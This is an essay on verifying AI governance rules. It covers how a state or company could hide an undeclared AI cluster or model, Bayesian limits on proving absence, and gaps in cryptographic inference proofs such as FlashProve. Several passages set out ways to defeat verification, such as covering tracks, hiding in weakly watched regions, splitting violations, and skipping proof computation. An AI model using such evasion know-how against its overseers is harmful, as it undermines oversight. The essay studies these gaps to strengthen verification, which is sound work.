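# Proving that no hidden AI system exists beside the verified one

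## What has to be proved besides the compliance of the declared system

AI verification means checking whether a company or state follows a rule about its AI systems, without relying on its word. The rule may be part of a law, a treaty or a voluntary agreement. Most proposed methods examine a system that the company or state has declared, and some could give strong evidence about that system. Whether it also has an undeclared system that the rule covers is a separate question.

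A company might run a server whose processor signs a statement about the software loaded on it. An outside checker can verify the signature and learn which program runs there. If the server in the next rack has this feature switched off, it produces no signature, so the checker learns nothing about it.

A developer could release a model that passed outside testing while its own researchers work with a stronger model that no tester has seen. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, that checks on public products miss such a model. They add that a checker could have a perfect set of tests and still be unaware of hidden models that ought to go through those tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy institute, warned in August 2026 that automating AI research could widen the gap between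 the models companies use internally and those available to the public.

The largest thing a state could hide is an entire data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that records a fingerprint of all information entering or leaving a data center, so that an auditor can later ask what any part of that information contained. But a state could accept the device at one site and run a second site that it never reported. The paper places undeclared computing "fully outside" its scope.

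### Correct declarations and complete ones

In all these cases, a Prover wants to convince a Verifier that it follows the rule. The Prover is a company or a government, and the Verifier may be a national regulator, a rival state or an international agency. The Prover begins with a declaration of what it has and does. Baker and colleagues propose that the declaration cover the ownership of large computing facilities and their use, including the models, training data and code involved.

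A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the Prover had to declare. The distinction comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear declarations for both. The company with two servers, the developer with two models and the state with two data centers could each submit a declaration that is correct in every line but incomplete because of what it omits. To check correctness, the Verifier starts from an item on the list. To check completeness, the Verifier must establish that nothing required is missing from the list, and has no item to start from.

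The two halves of a declaration also differ in sensitivity. A report on use exposes a company's models and algorithms, which competitors would most like to steal, so Baker and colleagues want the Verifier to examine it only through technology that keeps the contents confidential. They consider a report on ownership, which lists the locations and sizes of facilities, less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

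### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a common unit of comparison. Manufacturers mount the chips on boards with memory, several boards go into a server, and servers fill racks. Racks wired together form a cluster. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters, so a Prover can hide a cluster inside a building that the Verifier already knows about.

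During a training run, a cluster adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues use a peak rate of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100. At that rate, 5,000 H100s could perform at most about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Real runs reach only part of the peak rate.

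### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four subgoals:

- **1A. The Prover reports its declared uses accurately.** A company that says it trained a model on one dataset and in fact used another fails here. The check extends to inference and to work on the same chips that has nothing to do with AI.
- **1B. The declared uses have the properties that the rule requires.** An honest declaration can describe a violation. A developer might openly report a deployment and hope that nobody notices the missing approval, or declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences.
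- **2A. Known clusters do no undeclared large-scale work.** The Prover might run a secret training job at night on machines that the Verifier has already inspected.
- **2B. No undeclared large-scale clusters exist.** This covers separate sites, clusters inside known data centers, and chips that one owner has spread over many locations.

Together these subgoals imply compliance. Let *U* be the set of all the Prover's large-scale uses of computing, and *D* the set of declared ones. Subgoals 1A and 1B establish that everything in *D* complies. Any undeclared use must run on either a known cluster or one unknown to the Verifier. Subgoal 2A rules out undeclared work on known clusters and 2B rules out unknown clusters, so *U* = *D* and everything in *U* complies. Without 2B, *U* may also include work on hidden clusters, about which the Verifier knows nothing.

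A Verifier establishes each point with some probability. A Prover who means to cheat will violate the subgoal where the Verifier is least likely to catch it, so Baker and colleagues estimate the strength of a whole regime by its weakest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a violation of 1A, 1B or 2A and a 30% chance of detecting a hidden cluster. The regime then has about a 30% chance of detecting cheating, and better chip security or model tests would not raise it. This estimate assumes that all routes cost the Prover about the same, but a secret data center may well cost far more than falsifying a log, and some Provers would accept a higher risk of discovery to save the expense.

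The estimate also does not account for Provers who combine small violations. If the rule applies from 10,000 chips upward, a Prover could divert 6,000 chips in known clusters and hide another 6,000 elsewhere. Each violation would be under the limit, but the total would exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking each part against half the threshold as a buffer.

Even a perfect check of the declared system does not address 2B, as the recording device of Cankaya and colleagues illustrates. The Verifier picks *k* records at random and demands the data behind them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 3,200 picks, the Verifier has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of one record in a thousand. But every record in the pool comes from the monitored site. If the Prover keeps that site's records accurate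 and does the forbidden work at an unreported site, *p* = 0 and the chance of detection is zero for any *k*. Evidence about the unreported site has to come from other sources, such as chip sales, satellite images or people who worked there.

Other researchers divide the problem similarly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out three policy goals: locating AI computing hardware, checking that known hardware is not running a large training job, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. The first goal corresponds to 2B, and the paper treats it as a separate task.

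### Which hidden systems count

A Prover cannot prove that it has no hidden AI system of any kind, and doing so would hardly be worthwhile, since an ordinary laptop can run a small model. A hidden system matters only if it holds or produces something the rule covers: a model of a certain kind, training records, test results, or computing above a certain scale. The claim therefore needs a stated scope and a threshold.

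Baker and colleagues set their threshold at "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, to track the computing behind the most advanced models. A much lower threshold would cover computers in private homes. By their count, 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a Verifier who wanted to account for tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. They think a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, given how large the leading training runs have become. The exact number matters little, because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. Any threshold will also become outdated, because a given capability takes fewer chips as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that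 verification can hold back a particular capability indefinitely, but they think it can help oversee the newest capabilities while others prepare defenses.

The threshold limits which rules their methods can verify. A rule about 90% of a leading model's training data would be within reach, but a rule about all of it might not be, since a small computation would be enough to break that rule. They also concede that an advanced model may be dangerous even without mass deployment.

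Rules about files are even harder to verify. The weights of a large model may take up terabytes, but Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. Anyone who can copy the weights can hide them in a drawer, and a suppressed test report is even easier to hide. A Verifier who has accounted for every large cluster can conclude that nobody is secretly training such a model or serving it to millions of users, but not that no secret copy or unreported test result exists.

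The importance of 2B depends on the rule. If a treaty caps the computing power each party may own, 2B is the only subgoal the Verifier needs, because the cap applies however that power is used. If the question is whether a company runs the model it promised its customers, 1A is enough, and hidden data centers don't matter. A rule against training or deploying a certain kind of model requires both a search for hidden clusters and checks on what the known ones do.

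### Why computing is the thing to count

A Verifier could try to account for any resource that large-scale AI consumes. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large | Gaming cards and older chips blur the lower limit |
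| Algorithms | Relatively | Small | Similar methods serve small models too |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small | Developers of small models use similar collections |
| Skilled staff | Somewhat | Medium | Staff divide their time, and many people can learn the work |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large | Tracing a power plant's output to every user is hard |
| Water for cooling | No | Varies | Some data centers cool with chillers instead |

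Accounting for AI chips is preferable mainly because it is less intrusive than accounting for electricity, algorithms or data. To account for all electricity, a Verifier would have to inspect factories and households that have nothing to do with AI. To account for algorithms or data, it would have to search storage devices, which are small, numerous and full of other people's confidential information. AI chips are bulky in the quantities that matter, and few other activities need thousands of them. Electricity use can still help reveal a large AI data center, which draws an unusual amount of power for its size and often has its own substation, though an owner can spread the chips out to make the site less conspicuous.

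Computing is far from ideal as a quantity to control, because it has many more civilian uses than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track, as Cankaya and colleagues observe. Controlling it also works only while advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware. Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that advanced AI still needed this much, even after efficiency gains such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

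### The proposals of late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, or deliberately controlling its speed. They asked because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the passage quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. A company or country under that pressure will want to know that its rivals have slowed down everywhere, including at undisclosed sites.

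Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He called for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, and described this as the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Such evaluators could help a good deal with 1A, 1B and 2A, but they would probably learn of a hidden cluster only if the employees around them knew of it.

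His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, goes further and outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model work on the next generation. Both duties apply to models the public has never seen, so a regulator can enforce them only if it knows the models exist. Amodei also prefers limits on capability to caps on computing power. Capability limits may target the danger better, but they are harder to verify because they require all four subgoals, while a cap on ownership requires only 2B.

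Stricter proposals depend even more on completeness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities, and a single large enough undeclared cluster could defeat such a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*.

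The United States and China have not yet agreed to slow AI, so there is no such agreement to verify. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, in The Brussels Times, reports that their September summit produced a line for reporting AI emergencies but that Xi Jinping did not agree to a slowdown. The technical outlook is somewhat better. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. IFP's recommendations to the US government cover known and unknown sites separately. For known sites, industry and government should build one fully verifiable data center, and for unknown sites, the intelligence agencies should develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

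## Why absence is harder to prove than existence

The claim "there is an undeclared AI data center in this country" is existential, so a Verifier can prove it by finding a single one. Its denial is universal, because it covers every place where such a data center could stand. If *H(x)* means "there is a hidden system at place *x*", the claim is ∃*x* *H(x)* (*H* holds at some place) and the denial is ∀*x* ¬*H(x)* (*H* fails at every place).

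The philosopher Karl Popper called existential and universal claims "unilaterally decidable", in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. One find can verify an existential claim or refute a universal one, but no search can refute the first or verify the second, because "we cannot search the whole world". Popper was writing about strict claims, which have no limits of place or time. A treaty's claim that no hidden AI system exists is narrower. It concerns one country, one date and clusters above a certain size, so the number of places is finite and a Verifier could in principle visit them all. In practice there may be too many, or the Verifier may not know about some of them.

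An honest Prover has little evidence to offer that it has no hidden AI system. It can open every site it owns to the Verifier, but a dishonest Prover could open the same sites and keep one more secret. The Verifier would see the same thing in both cases.

More denials do not help much either. Stove, in *Popper on Scientific Statements* (online since 2009), points out that denials of existence never contradict one another. "There are no black ravens" and "there are no ravens of any other color" would both be true if there were no ravens at all. A Verifier that collects only statements of the form "there is nothing here" will never find a contradiction that exposes a lie. To find one, it needs a positive fact, such as a factory's record of 100,000 chips shipped to a country that has declared only 80,000.

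### Whether anyone can prove a negative

*You Can Prove a Negative* (Hales, 2005) rejects the common saying that nobody can prove a negative. Logicians prove negatives routinely, and the law that no statement is both true and false is itself a negative. A valid argument can also have a negative about the world as its conclusion. Hales gives the example that if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence of them in the fossil record, and there is none, so unicorns never existed.

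The argument is valid, but its strength depends on the first premise, and fossils preserve only a small part of past life. For a hidden cluster, the matching premise is "if there were a hidden cluster, we would have found it". A Prover that is hiding a cluster will try to make that premise false.

Hales concedes that a search cannot give certainty, since someone who believes in Bigfoot can always reply that he is in the next stand of trees. But Hales argues that all reasoning from experience has the same weakness, whether the conclusion is positive or negative. He cites the belief that all swans are white, which looked sound until black swans turned up in Australia. This example helps his case less than it seems to, because "all swans are white" is itself a claim that swans of any other color do not exist. A single bird was enough to prove that black swans exist, but the claim that there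 were none failed because nobody had looked in the right place, and a denial of hidden clusters might fail for the same reason.

Absence can be proved where someone can list all the places and search each one. Suppose an inspector is looking for an extra rack of servers in a building with 40 rooms. If the inspector searches all 40 and finds no rack, there is none, provided that nobody moved it during the search. A Prover could wheel the rack into a room that the inspector has already checked, so the inspector has to seal each room or have colleagues search them all at once. The inspector also needs a complete floor plan. If the Prover drew the plan and left out the basement, the rack could still be there even if the inspector finds nothing in the 40 rooms.

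Under the closed-world assumption, a term from database design, a program treats anything missing from its records as false. *Toward Sensor-Based Context Aware Systems* gives the example of a list of patients with chronic diseases. The program classes anyone not on the list as not chronically ill, however the list was put together. Under the open-world assumption, someone missing from the list may or may not be chronically ill. A Verifier should apply the open-world assumption to a Prover's declaration until it has independent grounds to think the declaration is complete.

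Logicians used to consider it a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, to conclude that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, describes a more recent view that the argument is reasonable if the body of knowledge is closed and someone has searched all of it. Her example is a 1987 study of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. The researchers had investigated Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in France for 15 years and reviewed the world literature. They found no evidence that scrapie infects people, which Cummings considers strong grounds for concluding that it does not.

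Scientists later relied on that conclusion, by analogy, when they assessed the risk from BSE, or mad cow disease, which did turn out to infect people. The original researchers had ruled out the risk only for scrapie. A Verifier would make a similar mistake if it confirmed that a country has no hidden cluster of 100,000 chips and concluded that it has none of 10,000.

### Closing the list or limiting a resource

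Suppose that a Verifier has no complete list of places where a hidden system could be, and no upper limit on any resource it would need. A cluster could then exist at an unlisted place, with chips, electricity and staff that nobody has counted. The Verifier's evidence would be the same with or without this cluster, so it cannot rule the cluster out. To prove absence, a method must either complete the list of places or set an upper limit on a resource that the hidden system cannot do without. Random inspections don't solve the problem, because the inspector needs a complete list from which to draw the sites.

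Limiting a resource works by subtraction. Let *T* be the total amount of the resource that the Prover could have, *A* the amount that the Verifier has accounted for, and *m* the least that a hidden system would need. If *T* − *A* < *m*, there is no hidden system, and the Verifier doesn't need to consider where one might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has received at most 100,000 AI chips, that inspectors have counted 97,000, and that the rule covers clusters of 5,000 or more. The 3,000 uncounted chips are too few to form such a cluster.

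A small error in the total can change the conclusion. If the country could have received 3% more chips than the records show, the remainder grows from 3,000 to 6,000, which is enough for a forbidden cluster. The resource must also have no good substitute, because a limit on new AI chips fails if the Prover can build the cluster from older chips that nobody counted.

This method still requires a complete list, but of chip sources instead of hiding places. The figure of 100,000 is correct only if the Verifier knows every factory and every import route. Those should be far easier to list than hiding places. A hidden cluster could sit in almost any large building with enough power, whereas an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a publication on security and strategy, describes the chip supply chain as concentrated.

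### How much an empty search should reassure

In practice a Verifier will rarely close a list completely, so it has to ask how much confidence an incomplete search can give. Here it meets another saying, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, takes this saying, which Donald Rumsfeld once applied to weapons in Iraq, and argues that it is false whenever three conditions hold:

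- The searcher is not already certain that the thing exists.
- The sign that the searcher is looking for is more likely to appear if the thing exists than if it does not.
- The searcher takes into account everything else that he or she knows.

The searcher must also have actually looked. A person who stays indoors will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear came by, so seeing none isn't evidence either way.

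When the conditions hold, Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let *q* be the Verifier's suspicion before the search, meaning the probability that there is a hidden system, and let *d* be the detection probability. Assume for the moment that searches never raise a false alarm. A search can then come up empty in two ways. Either there is a hidden system and the Verifier missed it, which has probability *q*(1 − *d*), or there is none, which has probability 1 − *q*. The remaining suspicion is the share of empty searches in which the Verifier missed something:

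*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

Suppose that *q* is 20%, *d* is 90%, and there are 1,000 Provers. Of these, 200 have a hidden system, and the Verifier catches 180 and misses 20. The other 800 are honest. So 820 searches find nothing, but 20 of those 820 Provers, or about 2.4%, have a hidden system. If *d* is only 50%, the Verifier misses 100 of the 200, and 100 of the 900 Provers whose searches find nothing, or about 11%, have a hidden system.

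| Suspicion before the search | After an empty search with *d* = 50% | With *d* = 90% | With *d* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Stephens points out that one can ask what an observation contributes, leaving aside how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. This helps answer critics who may object that *q*, the prior probability of a hidden system, is only an opinion. Two governments could start at 5% and 50% and still disagree after the same search. But if a search with a 90% chance of detecting a hidden system finds nothing, it divides the odds of one by ten for both governments, and they can agree on that reduction even if they never agree about each other's honesty.

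The result also depends on the Verifier's list of places to search. Let *c* be the probability that a hidden system, if there is one, is at a listed place, and let *s* be the probability that searching that place finds it. The probability that the search finds a hidden system, if there is one, is then *d* = *c* × *s*. If *c* is 60%, *d* cannot exceed 60%, however thoroughly the Verifier searches the listed places. If the Verifier first put the probability of a hidden system at 20%, finding nothing would lower it to about 9% at best.

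A search that finds nothing is therefore of little use without an estimate of *d*. Stephens suspects that the saying is popular partly because of statistics, where the same problem is familiar. When a trial finds no difference between a drug and a placebo, the drug may be useless, or the trial may have been too small to detect its effect. The chance that a trial detects a real effect is called its power, and nobody can calculate it from the negative result alone.

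### Finds and empty searches compared

*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) holds that the textbook examples of this argument are weak but not unsound. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a poor argument because people have no good test for ghosts and little reason to think they exist. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) compares the argument that a drug is toxic because a test showed a toxic effect with the argument that it is not toxic because a test showed none. The positive argument is stronger for a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests.

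Absence is harder to prove than existence because many tests often miss hidden systems but seldom raise false alarms. Suppose a satellite search has a 50% chance of detecting a hidden data center and a 1% chance of flagging an honest country. If the probability of a violation was 20% before the search, a detection multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the probability to 93%. An empty search only about halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 11%.

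To prove absence, the Verifier wants a method that rarely misses, even if it raises many false alarms. If a search detects 99% of hidden data centers and flags half of all honest countries, an alarm only doubles the odds that a hidden data center exists, but a search that finds nothing divides them by 50. However, half of the honest countries then face a further investigation, which they may well refuse.

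The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no technical expert had derived either one.

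If each inspection had an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret test program, three inspections would detect it with a probability of 49% and seven with a probability of 79%. If the inspections found nothing, an initial suspicion of 20% would fall to 11% after three or 5% after seven. The formula can't determine whether 5% is low enough. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

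How much an empty search can lower suspicion depends on how likely the search was to find something. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, explains that suspicion before a search must equal the average of the two possible levels of suspicion afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a find would raise suspicion, an empty search must lower it, but only slightly when a find was unlikely.

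Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, thinks this approach misses a practical use of arguments from absence. Scientists who study the distant past usually do not expect to find evidence of any particular event, yet they still argue from the absence of such evidence. Brewer defends this because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. A Verifier could likewise respond to an empty search by asking whether clouds hid part of the region or whether a cluster could be underground. This gives the Verifier a reason to keep looking, but no more confidence that the cluster is absent, which a government needs when deciding whether to stay in a treaty.

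### Testing the searcher

A Verifier can only use the formula if it knows *d*, which is a fact about its own methods. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) makes the same point about human perception: to conclude that something is absent, people must know that they would have noticed it. Mazor describes a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose works. Smelling the mandarin makes the shopper more confident that there are no durians, even though it provides no information about the shop's stock.

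The Verifier could test its analysts by giving them satellite images of data centers it already knows about, without telling them where they are, and counting how many they find. This would probably overstate *d*, the chance of detecting a hidden facility, because nobody built those data centers to escape notice. A better test would have one team try to conceal a facility, at least on paper, while another team looks for it.

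Mazor also observes that precise expectations make absence easier to detect. People notice at once that J is missing between I and K, but take longer to notice it is missing from a jumble of letters. Serial numbers could make missing chips easier to detect in the same way. If chip number 4,817 should be in a certain rack and is not, the inspector knows exactly which chip is missing.

### Provers who cover their tracks

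A Prover with a hidden data center can study the Verifier's methods and adapt to them. This differs from most examples in the literature on absence, such as testing a drug for toxicity or looking for fossils, where the thing being sought does not respond to the search.

Stephens's third condition covers this case. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the snow looks the same whether or not a bear came, so the lack of tracks is no longer evidence. In AI verification, the party suspected of running a hidden system is also the one who would cover up the signs of it.

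Even imperfect concealment can make an empty search much less informative. Suppose an observer would find 90% of uncovered tracks, but the friend completely covers them four times out of five. The detection probability drops to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and an empty search lowers a suspicion of 20% only to 17%. Detection becomes more likely if covering the tracks leaves marks of its own, such as brush strokes in the snow. Likewise, digging a hole to hide a cooling system might attract attention.

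A Prover can also choose where to hide a cluster. Suppose there are four possible regions, and the Verifier would detect a cluster with a probability of 90% in three of them and 10% in the fourth. If the Prover chose a region at random, the average detection probability would be 70%, and finding nothing would reduce a suspicion of 20% to 7%. But a Prover who knows how well the Verifier watches each region will build in the fourth, so *d* is 10% and finding nothing should reduce the suspicion only to 18%.

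The Verifier would do better to spread its effort evenly. If it could achieve a 60% chance of detection in every region, its average would be lower than before, but suspicion after an empty search would fall to 9%, because the Prover would have no weak region to choose. Keeping the pattern of searches secret also helps, since a Prover who has to guess faces the average chance of detection. Specifying the inspection methods in an agreement reduces this advantage.

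Strong detection may also deter Provers from cheating, though not all of them equally. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Provers would cheat, and a 90% chance of detection persuades 100 of them to comply. If the other 100 are ordinary cheaters, the Verifier misses 10 of them, so 10 of the 910 Provers who pass the search are cheating, or about 1%. But the remaining cheaters may be the ones who know of a gap in the search. If the Verifier would catch only 30% of them, it misses 70, and about 7% of the Provers who pass are cheating.

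### Combining methods

A Verifier can make up for weak methods by using several of them. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden cluster, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Together they detect 87.5% of violations. If the Verifier initially put the chance of a hidden cluster at 20%, finding nothing with all three methods lowers it to about 3%.

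Independence means that one method's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. This is a strong assumption. Suppose the Verifier checks electricity bills, looks for new substations in satellite images and tracks sales of large transformers. All three could miss a cluster inside a steel mill that already draws enough power. The more likely a hidden cluster is to be in a shared blind spot like this, the less the methods can do together.

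The table gives results for three methods that each detect 50% of hidden clusters overall. Some share of the clusters is invisible to all three methods, which fail independently of one another on the rest.

| Clusters invisible to all three methods | Clusters that the three methods miss together | Suspicion after an empty result, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 28% | 6.5% |
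| 40% | 40% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% |

In the last row, the second and third methods add nothing. In the other rows, further methods would lower the share of missed clusters, but never below the blind spot, which is the share invisible to every method. Repeating a single method runs into the same limit, because a cluster that was underground on the first satellite pass will probably still be underground on the twentieth.

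Baker and colleagues propose six verification layers, which they describe as largely independent. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips to record either network traffic or physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. A layer contains a mechanism for each of the four subgoals, so in principle it could verify compliance without the other layers.

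This variety should reduce shared blind spots, since a flaw in a chip's security does not stop an engineer from reporting a hidden cluster. But the layers that rely on people share a weakness. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A state that staffs a hidden cluster with a small group of trusted officers would weaken both. Many of the technical layers do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, so "largely independent" is still a judgment about designs rather than a measured result.

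### Redundancy and the weakest subgoal

Additional methods help only with the subgoal they check. Suppose a Verifier has three independent methods for detecting undeclared work on known clusters (2A), each with a 50% chance of success, and one method for detecting hidden clusters (2B), with a 20% chance. Together, the first three would catch 87.5% of violations on known clusters, but a violator could use a hidden cluster instead and face only a 20% chance of detection.

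The calculation therefore has two steps. Within a subgoal, the Verifier multiplies the chances of a miss, because a violation must escape every method that checks for it. Across subgoals, it takes the lowest detection probability, because the Prover needs only one way through. If *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the detection probability of method *i* for subgoal *j*, and the methods are independent, then

*D*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1 − (1 − *d*<sub>1*j*</sub>)(1 − *d*<sub>2*j*</sub>)…, and *D* for the whole regime is the smallest *D*<sub>*j*</sub>.

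A fourth method for 2A, also with a 50% detection rate, would raise detection for 2A to 94% but leave the regime's overall detection rate at 20%. A second independent method for 2B, even one as weak as the existing one, would raise the overall rate to 36%.

Baker and colleagues note that if the Prover instead splits a violation across several subgoals, discovery could become more or less likely, depending on the detection probabilities and how they are correlated. If the Prover uses two routes and each independently carries a 30% risk of discovery, the overall risk is 51%. But half a violation may be much harder to notice than a whole one. If splitting it reduces the risk on each route to 10%, the overall risk is 19%, which is lower than the 30% risk of carrying out the whole violation on one route.

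## What cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can rule out

Cryptographers can build proofs that a liar has almost no chance of forging, so the detection probability is close to 100% and the Verifier hardly needs the formulas for weak searches. But a proof rules out only what contradicts the statement it proves, and most statements that cryptographers can prove about AI concern a system the Prover has chosen to show.

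### Proof that a model gave a reply

A user of a hosted AI model cannot tell from a response's text which model wrote it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider prove which one did. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

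The provider first uses a hash function to publish a commitment to the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can find two files that produce the same string. If the provider later changes a single weight, the weights no longer match the commitment.

After answering a request, the provider generates a proof. Running a model is a long chain of additions, multiplications and table lookups, and the provider commits to every intermediate result. It must then show that each result follows from the earlier ones, without revealing any of them. In simplified form, the provider's numbers define one polynomial and correct arithmetic would define another. If any step is wrong, the two polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree at most *n* agree at no more than *n* points. A checker who picks one of *F* points at random will therefore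 accept a false computation with probability at most *n*/*F*. With *n* = 2<sup>30</sup> and *F* = 2<sup>128</sup>, that is 2<sup>−98</sup>. In practice, a hash of the provider's commitments determines the point, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the provider.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security gives these figures:

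| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary software | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

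The last row compares the proofs only with prompt processing, as Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Even so, proving has become much faster. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to the summary of Anthropic's technical report in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

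### Gaps within a single reply

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token that the model ranks highest after a given text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, notes that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose among likely tokens. It also accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

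Arithmetic creates a further gap. Ordinary AI software rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations and on how many requests the chip handles together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. This version's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the 6.8% rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's test, none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A provider that wants to prove its replies exactly would therefore have to serve the whole-number version.

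Sable covers the entire reply, including the sampling and where the model stops. It proved a 4,096-token sequence through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. But the proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026), an independent project despite its name, keeps the provider's ordinary software and checks random samples of the computation afterwards. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. The system draws three groups of 105 samples, and if a provider cheats on half of the computation, the chance that every sample in a group misses it is 2<sup>−105</sup>. The chance has to be this small because a hash picks the samples, so the provider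 can privately retry until it gets samples that miss the cheating. After 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, its chance of success is still only about 2<sup>−41</sup>. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples in total and 6.6 times as much proving work.

Mistakes in a proof system can also allow false claims to pass verification. These systems calculate modulo a prime number, so in a toy system with the prime 7, 2 and 9 count as equal. A provider could then report 2 when the correct result is 9. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every number. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

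### Replies that come without a proof

Better engineering may close most of these gaps, but it would not help the Verifier find a second model. A developer could commit to the model it sells and validly prove every public reply while letting its researchers use a stronger model internally. Song explains that even for a proven reply, the provider shows that it holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU did the work.

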